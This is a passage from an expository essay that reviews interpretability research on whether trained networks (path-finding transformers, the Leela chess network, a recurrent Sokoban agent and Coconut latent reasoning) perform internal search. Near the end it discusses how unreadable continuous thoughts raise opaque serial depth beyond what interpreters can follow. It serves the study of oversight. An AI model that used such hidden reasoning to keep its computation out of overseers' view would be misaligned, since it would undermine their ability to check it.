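With written steps, a network doing depth-first search receives a record of the vertices visited so far and only has to choose the next one. This helped in that three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested. But larger graphs were still harder to learn, and larger models didn't solve the problem. The same was true when Saparov and colleagues split each step into choosing a visited vertex and then one of its unvisited children.

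Here too, the training examples made a big difference. One network was right only 15% of the time when it had to backtrack 15 vertices, but inserting blanks at random places in the training records raised its accuracy to 87%.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a version of Brinkmann's tree task in which a one-layer transformer writes down its steps. The model can write the path from the goal up to the root and then reverse it, using the written steps in place of the extra layers.

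### Mazes and other ways to find a path

Some transformers find paths without expanding them layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes networks that find short paths using distances between their internal representations of edges, and notes that others use distances between nodes. Such a network doesn't need to work out a whole route if it can pick whichever next step looks closest to the goal. This is closer to one-shot evaluation, repeated for each step of the output.

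It would also fit the findings of *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), in which transformers learned connectivity almost perfectly on grids but generalized poorly on disconnected chains. The paper suggests that grids are easier because they fit into a low-dimensional space.

The best evidence so far from maze-solving networks concerns how they represent the maze rather than whether they search it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two six-layer transformers with about 19 million weights each. The models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Their input lists the connections between neighbouring cells, separated by semicolons. Attention heads in the first layer gather each connection at the semicolon that follows it, much as the first layer of Brinkmann's model gathers edges.

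Spies and colleagues then switched the network's internal representations of individual maze connections on or off. The network often changed its route as if the maze had changed, and adding connections worked better than removing them. So the network uses an internal map, but we can't tell from this whether it finds its route by backward chaining, merging sets or some other method.

*TACIT* (2026) argues that a maze-solving transformer doesn't build its path step by step. The network produces a picture of the solution over a series of generation steps, and in all 20 samples examined, the beginning, middle and end of the path appeared at the same step. But each step runs the maze through eight layers, which could expand paths before any appear in the picture. Merging sets could also make a whole path appear at once, because it doesn't work outward from the start alone.

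### Which thresholds do these networks pass?

| Process | Are there several alternatives? | Do new candidates grow from earlier ones? | Do scores decide which ones grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining from the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Partial paths in register tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Favouring children that have children | Yes | No | No |
| Merging sets of reachable vertices | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

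Backward chaining is look-ahead along a single line, in reverse. It takes several rounds, but it doesn't count as search if search means comparing alternatives, because in a tree the network can find the right path without exploring a wrong one.

Merging sets has a much better claim to being search. The network represents many possible paths, extends them over several rounds and can select among them by whether they reach the goal. This meets the broad iterative definition, and arguably also Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since the goal provides an explicit criterion inside the network. However, that criterion is only pass or fail, and it comes from the input. The process fails the strictest definition because its expansion is unguided, as is also true of breadth-first search.

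The evidence that expansion is unguided is stronger for Brinkmann's network, where the register tokens start climbing without any information about the goal. Saparov and colleagues' analysis leaves out operations that don't contribute to the answer, so it shows that the network merges sets along the correct path but provides less evidence about the wrong ones. If the network stopped extending a wrong path early because it looked unpromising, the analysis could easily miss it.

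### Has anyone found expansion guided by scores?

The closest case runs over several forward passes. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studied a two-layer transformer that feeds its final internal state back in as the next input, instead of turning it into a word. In theory, this state can hold all the nodes within c steps of the start after c passes:

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × the sum of u(v) over all v in V(c),

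where V(c) is the set of those nodes, |V(c)| is their number, and u(v) is the vector that represents node v. Each pass adds the nodes one step further out. Every node has equal weight, so this is again unguided.

The trained network differed from the theory by giving more weight to the newest nodes, and most of all to those on a path to the correct answer. At the third step, the average attention score was 1.67 for edges on such a path, 0.67 for all edges leading out of the newest nodes, and 0.08 for edges from unreachable nodes.

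The preference remained when the researchers trained the network to predict a random node from the newest layer of the search, which suggests that it didn't depend on training examples that always showed the correct path. The network solved nearly all the puzzles with either kind of training, while a 12-layer transformer that wrote its steps in words solved 83%.

Such a preference could be a mild form of guidance, but the network still kept other nodes as candidates. The experiment also didn't test whether lowering a node's weight would stop the network from extending it. Because the question includes two possible destinations, one of which is reachable, the network may just be detecting nodes that are connected to one of them.

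A model can guide its search more easily when it writes the search down. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) shows that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can reproduce a given search strategy's next choice if its input contains the search so far.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, combine the two kinds of expansion. They describe a transformer that writes out a depth-first search but, before each move, checks which unvisited children lead to the goal within a certain distance. It moves to one of these if it can, and otherwise continues as usual. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the check lets it look

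1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead, which is three steps for four layers and nine for six. The check itself is unguided, since the network extends the sets of reachable nodes whether or not they look promising. But its result decides which node the model explores next, so the written search is guided.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that suitable weights exist for this design, but they trained only a two-layer version, which doesn't perform the check. None of these studies found a trained transformer that used scores to decide which paths to extend within a single forward pass.

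## Does the Leela chess network compare lines of play or follow one?

Leela's developers built its network to win at chess, and it is far larger than the path-finding transformers, which researchers trained in order to study how they work. Nobody has worked out the Leela network's whole algorithm, but three studies of its internals have traced how it handles future moves.

### What the network learned from

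In Leela's full engine, according to Sandmann and colleagues, every simulated line starts at the current position and, at each step, follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of everything the engine has examined below that move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is how often the engine has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a number that grows slowly. If T is 100, an untried move with a probability of 5% gets a bonus of 0.5c, while a move with a probability of 40% and 60 tries gets only about 0.07c. In this guided expansion, the engine will soon try the first move, but will mostly leave it alone afterward if its Q turns out to be low.

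The network learns to predict the outcome of this search. In training games, the engine plays against itself and records how many simulated lines went through each move. If 600 of 800 lines went through one move, the training target for that move is 75%. A second output, the value head, learns to predict the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues note that their version of the network learned from searches by an earlier Leela model.

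Training thus rewards the network for producing in one pass what the engine needs many passes to find. The network could do this better by searching internally, but also by learning any pattern that predicts which move the engine's search will select.

Each of the network's 15 layers has 24 attention heads. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million weights in total, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million. Information can flow between any two squares. The input encodes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn the geometry of the board from scratch. Its multilayer perceptrons are unusually small, so attention does much of the computation.

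All three studies mainly examined the network without its external search. In that setup, the network chooses each move in a single forward pass, as Erik Jenner explained in AXRP's *38.3* (2024). After the last layer, an output step scores each move using only the final states of the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. The score of knight to g6 therefore depends only on the final states of the knight's square and g6. If the network has computed that a rook can then give checkmate on h4, this can affect the score only if attention carries the information to one of those two squares by the last layer.

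The output step is clearly one-shot evaluation, because it scores all the moves in parallel and turns the scores into probabilities. Any look-ahead has to happen in the 15 layers before it.

### Tracing the third move

The studies count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate in the knight puzzle is the third move. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one first move wins. They removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve, since shallow patterns might be enough for those. They also removed puzzles that Leela got wrong, because it would be hard to know which line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

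They then patched one square in one layer at a time, replacing its activations with those from a slightly altered board, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the late layers. In between, the square where the third move lands became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%.

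For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the landing square of the first or third move. The average of these was only 0.55.

One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, carries much of this information back to the first move. It has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. One of these weights brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

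The network also seems to compute what the third move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they stopped the heads for the piece that made that move from reading its new square. If the third move put a rook on h4, for instance, this would hide what the rook attacks from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

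A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These results show that representations of a future move affect the present choice. The claim that they also show an algorithm is more controversial. The LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* calls "look-ahead" a fuzzy term and interprets the same findings differently.

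A network could produce similar results by recognising patterns. It might have learned that a knight landing next to the enemy king is strong when a pawn must capture it and a rook can reach a certain file. It would probably store parts of this pattern at g6 and h4, and an attention head would have to combine them. Patching h4 would then spoil the answer, and a probe could read h4 from the activations.

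But the pattern would have to be very general, because the same head works across thousands of puzzles with different pieces and squares. A rule that identifies a strong follow-up wherever it occurs and uses it to choose the first move is already a form of look-ahead. The disagreement is partly about how general a pattern has to be to count as an algorithm.

The evidence also comes from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the two squares differed, so the mechanism may be partly specific to sacrifices.

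Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines, and their measurements would probably have missed such a comparison. Their puzzles have only one good line. Even if the network also examined a bad alternative, disrupting it would tend to make the correct move more likely, but in their comparison with other squares they looked for the largest decreases in its likelihood.

### Looking further ahead without more rounds

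Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 additional puzzles for the seventh. Patching the fifth move's landing square usually affected the choice of the first move, but the size of the effect varied greatly between types of puzzle. The effect of the seventh move was small, and a probe could identify its landing square only slightly better than in a random network. Seven moves therefore seems to be about the limit of the network's look-ahead.

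The effects were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the follow-up landed on a different square, as in the knight puzzle. They were weakest when the follow-up landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. This order was the same for the third and fifth moves, and roughly the same for the seventh. Head 12 in layer 12 responded to similar arrangements at all three distances, so the network seems to use some of the same mechanisms for near and distant moves.

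This head doesn't repeat a step, because a head runs only once per forward pass and can't use its own result to look further ahead. In some five-move puzzles, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. A network can therefore look five moves ahead without running five rounds, just as the path-finding networks could join partial paths instead of following every edge in turn.

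In both studies, patching the square of Black's reply had little direct effect unless one of White's moves landed there too. This needs explaining, because a program that plays out a line has to work out Black's reply before it can choose White's next move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that disrupting the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

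Cruz found that probes can identify the replies with high accuracy, so the network does contain this information. The fourth move was harder for them to identify than the fifth. If the network worked through the line in order, we might expect the opposite, since the fifth move depends on the fourth. Perhaps it finds a promising pair of White moves first and computes less about the reply between them.

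### Two good lines in the same position

To test whether Leela represents alternative lines, Cruz needed puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and at least 70% to the second and third moves that followed each. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, so that patching one line would not directly overwrite the other. The main line could not end in checkmate, because the network treats such positions differently. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

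Cruz used altered boards that weaken both lines, A and B, then patched one square at a time. Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently made A more likely, and vice versa. Patching the landing square of B's *third* move often made A's first move more likely too. The network therefore seems to represent and use a follow-up to each first move.

Cruz shows the sizes of these effects only as curves, without summary figures comparable to 1.88 and 0.55. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line, which Cruz attributes largely to the network splitting its probability between the two lines. The curves cover 267 puzzles in four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71. In at least half of the puzzles, the network noticeably favored one of the two lines.

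Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. However, a shift from B to A doesn't show that it compares them before the output step, because the probabilities always have to add up to 100%. If s(A) is the score of A's first move, then

log odds of A = s(A) − log(sum of e^s over all the other moves).

The log odds of A rise whenever the score of B falls, even if s(A) stays the same. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If a patch lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, which increases the log odds of A by 0.73.

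An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by measuring s(A) directly. If patching B's third move changes s(A), the lines interact inside the network. If it changes only s(B), the network evaluates the two lines independently, and the output step compares them.

Cruz's analysis of head 12 in layer 12 supports the second explanation. In the puzzles with two lines, the head moves information from A's third move to A's first, and from B's third move to B's first, but carries little between the lines. This looks like one-shot evaluation of two short lines of play, in which the network extends and scores each line separately and the output step favours the better one. This may count as search if search only means comparing several lines.

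The lines mixed more in positions where two different first moves both lead to checkmate on the third move. Cruz found no such puzzles on Lichess and had to construct some. In these positions, the same head also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign of sophisticated evaluation, but a few artificial positions are weak evidence. The network didn't always choose one of the checkmates, so the mixing could also be a mistake in an unfamiliar situation.

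### Correct answers that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues looked at the same network from another angle. Their version of the logit lens shows which move it would choose if all the layers after a given point added nothing, and they had these provisional versions play chess against one another:

| Last layer that contributes | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
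| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| Full network | 2,268 |

Most of the improvement comes either before layer 5 or after layer 11. Until about layer 12, the network's ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to its final ranking. The provisional probabilities are about as spread out in the middle layers as at the end, so the later layers do more than raise the probability of a move that already ranked first.

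Some provisional choices were better than the final one. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which some earlier layer favoured the correct first move but the full network chose another. The full network solved 23,601 puzzles of the same kind. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one.

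Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe identified the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Patching that square still had an unusually large effect, and so did removing the single attention weight that connects it to the first move. The later layers apparently overrode a solution the network had already represented.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe moves. To measure such preferences, they used concepts from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of one's own king and threats from the opponent. They calculated how much each layer's provisional choice would change a concept on average:

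average change = the sum over all legal moves of (probability of the move × change it causes).

If a move with a 75% probability improves king safety by 20 points, and the only other move reduces it by 40, the average change is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The early and middle layers tended to favour attack, while the late layers put more weight on safety.

They then found the direction in the network's activations that strengthens each preference and pushed the activations the opposite way. Reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the recovery wasn't just a side effect of damaging the network.

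This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override. But with the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the intervention does more than restore answers the network had dropped. Chess puzzles reward bold moves much more often than ordinary positions do, so some of the improvement probably comes from making the network bolder.

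### Rounds of evaluation or a series of heuristics?

If the changing preferences came from search, a move should lose its lead because of what the network has found out about it.

The network's changing preferences look more like a series of familiar rules of thumb. In the mate in two that Sandmann and colleagues examined layer by layer, the network favoured captures first, then checks, then a quiet rook move. The shift from attack to safety also appears when they average over many positions. If the network tested moves one after another, we would expect the order to vary more, because different moves would fail in different positions.

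The forgotten checkmates are also evidence against a careful comparison of lines. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. A search that had established a forced checkmate should not then discard it. A network that adds up many considerations could do so if the follow-up move is only one of them and a strong preference for safety outweighs it.

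In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the override happened in the final perceptron. That perceptron processes each square separately and can't bring in new information from other squares, so the network can't have changed its choice by examining another line at that point.

The network also doesn't make full use of its ability to evaluate the resulting positions. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, its value head rated the position after the correct move as better than the position after the move it chose, but the researchers had to give the network each position as a new input to get those ratings. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela solved 95.9% of puzzles when a program used the value head to evaluate the result of every legal move, compared with 88.6% when the network picked a move in a single pass. If the network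 already evaluated each resulting position this well inside one pass, evaluating them separately would improve its score less.

The training target can't explain the mistakes either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, and an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have rewarded the right answer, but they probably never came up in the training games.

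The network may still use more than heuristics, since its playing strength rises sharply at about the layer where information from the third move reaches the first. The logit lens may also miss some of what happens before then. The output step reads only the squares where a move starts and lands, so a correct continuation stored at h4 can't affect the provisional choice until a head carries it to one of those squares. The network could therefore process a line for several layers without any visible change in the provisional choice.

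### Do early scores decide which lines the network extends?

The experiments show that Leela uses representations of future moves, and they give reasonable evidence that it can represent two lines at once. They don't show that it extends a line because an earlier evaluation was favourable, since none of the three studies lowered the evaluation of a first move to see whether its continuation disappeared.

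A few results suggest that any such guidance is limited. Cruz found that head 12 in layer 12 carries information along the best line even in puzzles where Leela rates a different first move higher, and the same happens in the forgotten puzzles. A low final probability evidently doesn't prevent the network from looking ahead. But it may have rated the correct move in a forgotten puzzle more highly while it was looking ahead, since that move was its top choice at some earlier layer.

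The network also has few layers left for a second round after the known look-ahead. Information about the third move reaches the first move's square mainly around layer 12, and at most three layers follow. To use the result for guided expansion, the network would have to choose another line, extend it and bring back the new result within those layers. Guided expansion could still happen earlier, through parts of the network that nobody has identified.

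The network can't examine every three-move sequence closely, so a quick judgement in the early layers might decide which first moves are worth following up. That would be guided expansion that narrows the candidates once. Or the heads might respond directly to features of the board, such as a piece that can give check, without using any score for the first move.

Cruz's puzzles with two good lines would be a good test of whether the network's early evaluations guide which line it extends. If so, making line A look worse in an early layer should make A's third move harder to read from the network's activations, and B's might become easier. If the network extends both lines regardless, only its final choice should change.

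### What "without search" means in the DeepMind system

Ruoss and colleagues first called their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, with "without search" referring to how the system plays. In the version that scores each legal move separately, the range of possible winning chances is divided into 128 equal parts. The network gives each part a probability, and the program calculates the average winning chance. If the network gave equal probability to winning chances of 60% and 70%, the move would score 65%.

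Yoav Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, objects that the system owes a great deal to search. The network learned to predict the results of searches by Stockfish, which spent up to 0.05 seconds on each combination of a position and a move. Goldberg estimates that this is enough time to evaluate about 250,000 positions. There were 15.3 billion combinations, so producing the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching.

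Goldberg also found a small amount of search in the playing program. When several moves all seem certain to win, the network can't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, so the program may switch between plans without ever finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule for games against humans and bots. If the five best moves all have a predicted winning chance above 99%, the program uses Stockfish, an engine that searches, to confirm this and choose among them. The rule affects only positions that are already won.

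The phrase does not cover what happens inside the network. The comparison between White's legal moves happens outside it, so any internal search would have to concern what follows a given move. Jenner and colleagues think such look-ahead is possible because the DeepMind network resembles Leela's in design and strength, but they tested only Leela.

Ruoss and colleagues did test whether more layers help, partly because deeper networks might be able to carry out more steps of a search. They trained small networks that had the same total number of weights but different depths:

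| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Going from 4 layers to 8 helped a lot, but going from 16 to 32 didn't help. Depth is clearly useful, though the poor result for 4 layers suggests that the individual figures are not very reliable. The levelling off could mean that the network does little step-by-step work beyond a certain point. It could also mean that training fails to turn the extra layers into extra rounds, or that the deeper networks lose as much from being narrower as they gain from depth.

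## What changes when a network can reuse its layers?

The known look-ahead in Leela's network leaves few layers for a second round. A network that can reuse its layers can start another round if time allows. Several detailed studies examine one such network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

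Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on such levels by trial and error, without giving it a search program or a model of the game's rules. The network they found most reliable has three layers, which run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network therefore applies nine layers in sequence before each move, although it has weights for only three. It also keeps its internal state between moves, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

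The state has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, so detailed information spreads about one square per layer.

### Extra time as a test of planning

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Guez and colleagues instead proposed three signs of planning that we can measure from outside: the network copes with new situations, learns from relatively little data, and does better when it has more time.

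The network passed all three tests. It solved 99% of new levels, and with seven boxes instead of four its success rate fell by only 3.5%. When trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels. For a smaller network with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%.

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing time by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the layers kept running. The network then solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

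The third test is the most relevant to rounds of search. A process that has scored a fixed list of moves gains nothing from running again on the same board, so the improvement suggests that later steps build on earlier ones. But those steps don't necessarily compare candidates, since the method for finding the square root of 2 also improves its answer with every step and has only one candidate at a time.

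Repeating layers within a move also mattered less than one might expect. A version with nine separate layers and one tick learned more slowly than the version with three layers and three ticks, but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5%. The nine-layer version still reused its layers from one move to the next. A version that ran a single layer nine times did worse than both on the easier levels, probably because it had too few weights.

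### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They trained two kinds of probe on the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. One kind predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never". The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board.

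The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

The next experiment tested whether the network uses these plans, because a network can represent a winning line and still play something else, as Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long way in 90–99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56–81%. With patterns from untrained probes,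 it did so in 28–34% and 4–32%, respectively.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they changed the direction the probe read for a box, the network pushed the box in the new direction in 49% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked. Once they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

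The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts to do this. The agreement between the plan and the agent's later moves scored 51 out of 100 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at similar times in other levels, and then rose faster than usual. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. It also raised the success rate by 4.7%, and helped most in levels with long solutions. Training apparently rewarded circling because it gives the network more ticks before a push that it can't undo.

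Yet Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from this study, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and a probe trained to read the value of a plan failed. The waiting that a level required also didn't match the number of positions the best-first method A* had to examine.

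### How the network builds a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found some of what was missing by examining the network's weights directly. The network has 96 channels across its three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers represent planned movements. A high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

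Clearing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while clearing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. If "box right" is active on a square, one set of weights activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another set works in reverse, from the targets.
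3. Weaker weights pass activity to a channel for a different direction, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
4. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the channels, which stops the route from running through them.

The weights in steps 2 and 3 determine where a box ends up after each push, so they contain part of the rules of Sokoban, which nobody gave the network.

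Routes can also compete, as in one level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the first tick. Channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network can represent two candidates at once and select one internally, which the 2024 study had not found.

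### Does a blocked path make another one grow?

Guided expansion requires that a poor evaluation of one partial plan affect which plan the network extends next. Taufeeque and colleagues traced a case that comes close to this. In a level of 20 by 20 squares, the network was working backward from a target and reached a junction where the route could go straight up or turn. It extended the route straight up, because straight extensions are stronger, then turned at a wall and ran into another one.

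The negative value at that second wall then spread back along the route, square by square, and weakened the choice that had won at the junction. The alternative route began to grow and eventually met the one coming from the box, which solved the level.

To check this explanation, the researchers changed the negative values near the last wall to positive ones. The network no longer backed out, and its plan ran straight through the wall.

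They also tested the mechanism on a larger scale. They collected moments from 512 levels when the activity on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activity on a neighbouring square had become negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves (roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead) and 48.9% in the channels for nearer moves. Negative values in the nearer-move channels also have other causes, including the competition between directions.

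This is clearer evidence of guided expansion than anything found in Leela or the path-finding transformers, because the researchers changed the result of one partial plan and saw the effect on another. But the large test covered only the decline of a blocked route. The evidence that an alternative grows in its place comes from the worked example.

Whether hitting a wall counts as a score is also debatable. Depth-first search backs out of dead ends too, and it tries candidates in a fixed order regardless of what they look like. One could describe the Sokoban network as always trying straight ahead first and turning when that fails. However, the network grows several routes in parallel, and which ones survive depends on their relative strength, a graded comparison that dead ends affect.

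However, a route's strength is a poor measure of its quality. In another experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The longer route won when each had two squares left, because it arrived with stronger activity, but it lost when it had three squares left and the shorter one had two. The network usually finds short routes because they tend to connect first, not because it compares lengths. So its expansion seems to depend on whether a route is open and how strongly it is active, with no sign that it depends on how good the finished plan would be.

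In these channels, the same number represents both a route and its score, so experimenters also can't lower the score while leaving the route in place. Bush and colleagues' intervention has a similar problem. Marking the short route as "never" could have either lowered its score or deleted it, and the researchers also pushed the agent directly toward the long route.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks of this design, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. Their explanation is still incomplete because they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, for no apparent reason.

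### Other limits remain

A network that reuses its layers can run many rounds without needing more layers, but the number of useful rounds can still be small. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the Sokoban network on larger boards with long zigzag corridors. It solved these up to a size of 15 by 15 and failed at every larger size, however long it waited.

The later paper found that this happens because activity fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the network's state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25 and versions of the backtracking level up to 40 by 40, but multiplying them by 1.4 could leave the plan stuck in a loop. The network had trained only on small boards, so training had never rewarded it for keeping a longer route active.

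Planning in Sokoban may not require recurrence. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of plans in a network that runs each layer once. Guez and colleagues' best network of that kind solved 96% of levels, only three percentage points fewer than the recurrent one.

### Transformers that run their layers again

Transformers can reuse their layers in two main ways. The first is the looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, which sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Running a block of eight layers ten times applies 80 layers in sequence but requires weights for only eight.

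The other way is to feed the final state of one forward pass into the next, as the two-layer transformer in *Reasoning by Superposition* does. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for language models in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They called the method Coconut and each of these states a continuous thought. The model repeats the step a fixed number of times and then writes its answer.

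Either method adds serial steps that are not written out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that if nobody can interpret the continuous thoughts, opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the number of thoughts. A hundred thoughts would raise the upper bound on that depth for Gemma 3 27B to more than a million steps. If a tool such as the logit lens could reliably translate each thought into words, the count would restart at every thought. If a model could also save unreadable states and return to them in later conversations, its opaque serial depth would have no fixed limit.

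None of this determines what the extra steps do. Giving a transformer more loops or making the Sokoban agent wait would show whether the extra steps help, but not whether the network uses them to compare candidates.

### Can one hidden state hold many paths?

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut lets a model carry out a breadth-first search. Their main evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they created. Each puzzle lists statements about invented categories, such as "every sterpus is a zumpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The statements form a graph, and the correct category is the one connected to the person by a path.

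Researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts. To see what the thoughts contained, they made the model switch to writing after one or two of them and recorded the probability of each possible next category. In one puzzle, the most probable category after one thought was "lempus", at 33%. After two thoughts, it was "rorpus", at 87%, which follows from a different first step, so the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought. Across the test puzzles, probability was spread more evenly after the first thought than after the second.

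But a model that is unsure what comes next will always spread its probability over several words, whether or not it is following several paths. The accuracy figures also suggest that the thoughts had little to do with the success on ProsQA:

| Training method | ProsQA | School mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Written steps gradually replaced with continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
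| Written steps gradually replaced with fixed pause tokens | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Written steps gradually removed, nothing added | 95.5% | 21.6% |

A pause token is a meaningless placeholder. The model can process all the pauses in one pass, so they add parallel computation but no extra rounds. On ProsQA, pause tokens did almost as well as continuous thoughts, and so did removing the written steps and putting nothing in their place. Most of the improvement therefore came from the gradual training. On the mathematics problems, feeding the state back made a difference.

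Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested the claim more directly. They compared four methods of hidden reasoning, including Coconut. For three of the four, accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed when the models used no continuous thoughts. They also added random noise, about 100 times as large as the thoughts, just before the answer. A Llama model trained with Coconut still solved 99.4% of the ProsQA puzzles, the same as before. On the mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 37% to 21%, and GPT-2's fell from 34% to 4%.

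Cui and colleagues therefore used GPT-2 and the mathematics problems to look for breadth-first search, after modifying Coconut's training so that the model could switch to writing partway through. They let it take between one and five steps in hidden states, then had it write the rest of the solution 100 times with some randomness. For comparison, they did the same with the first steps in writing:

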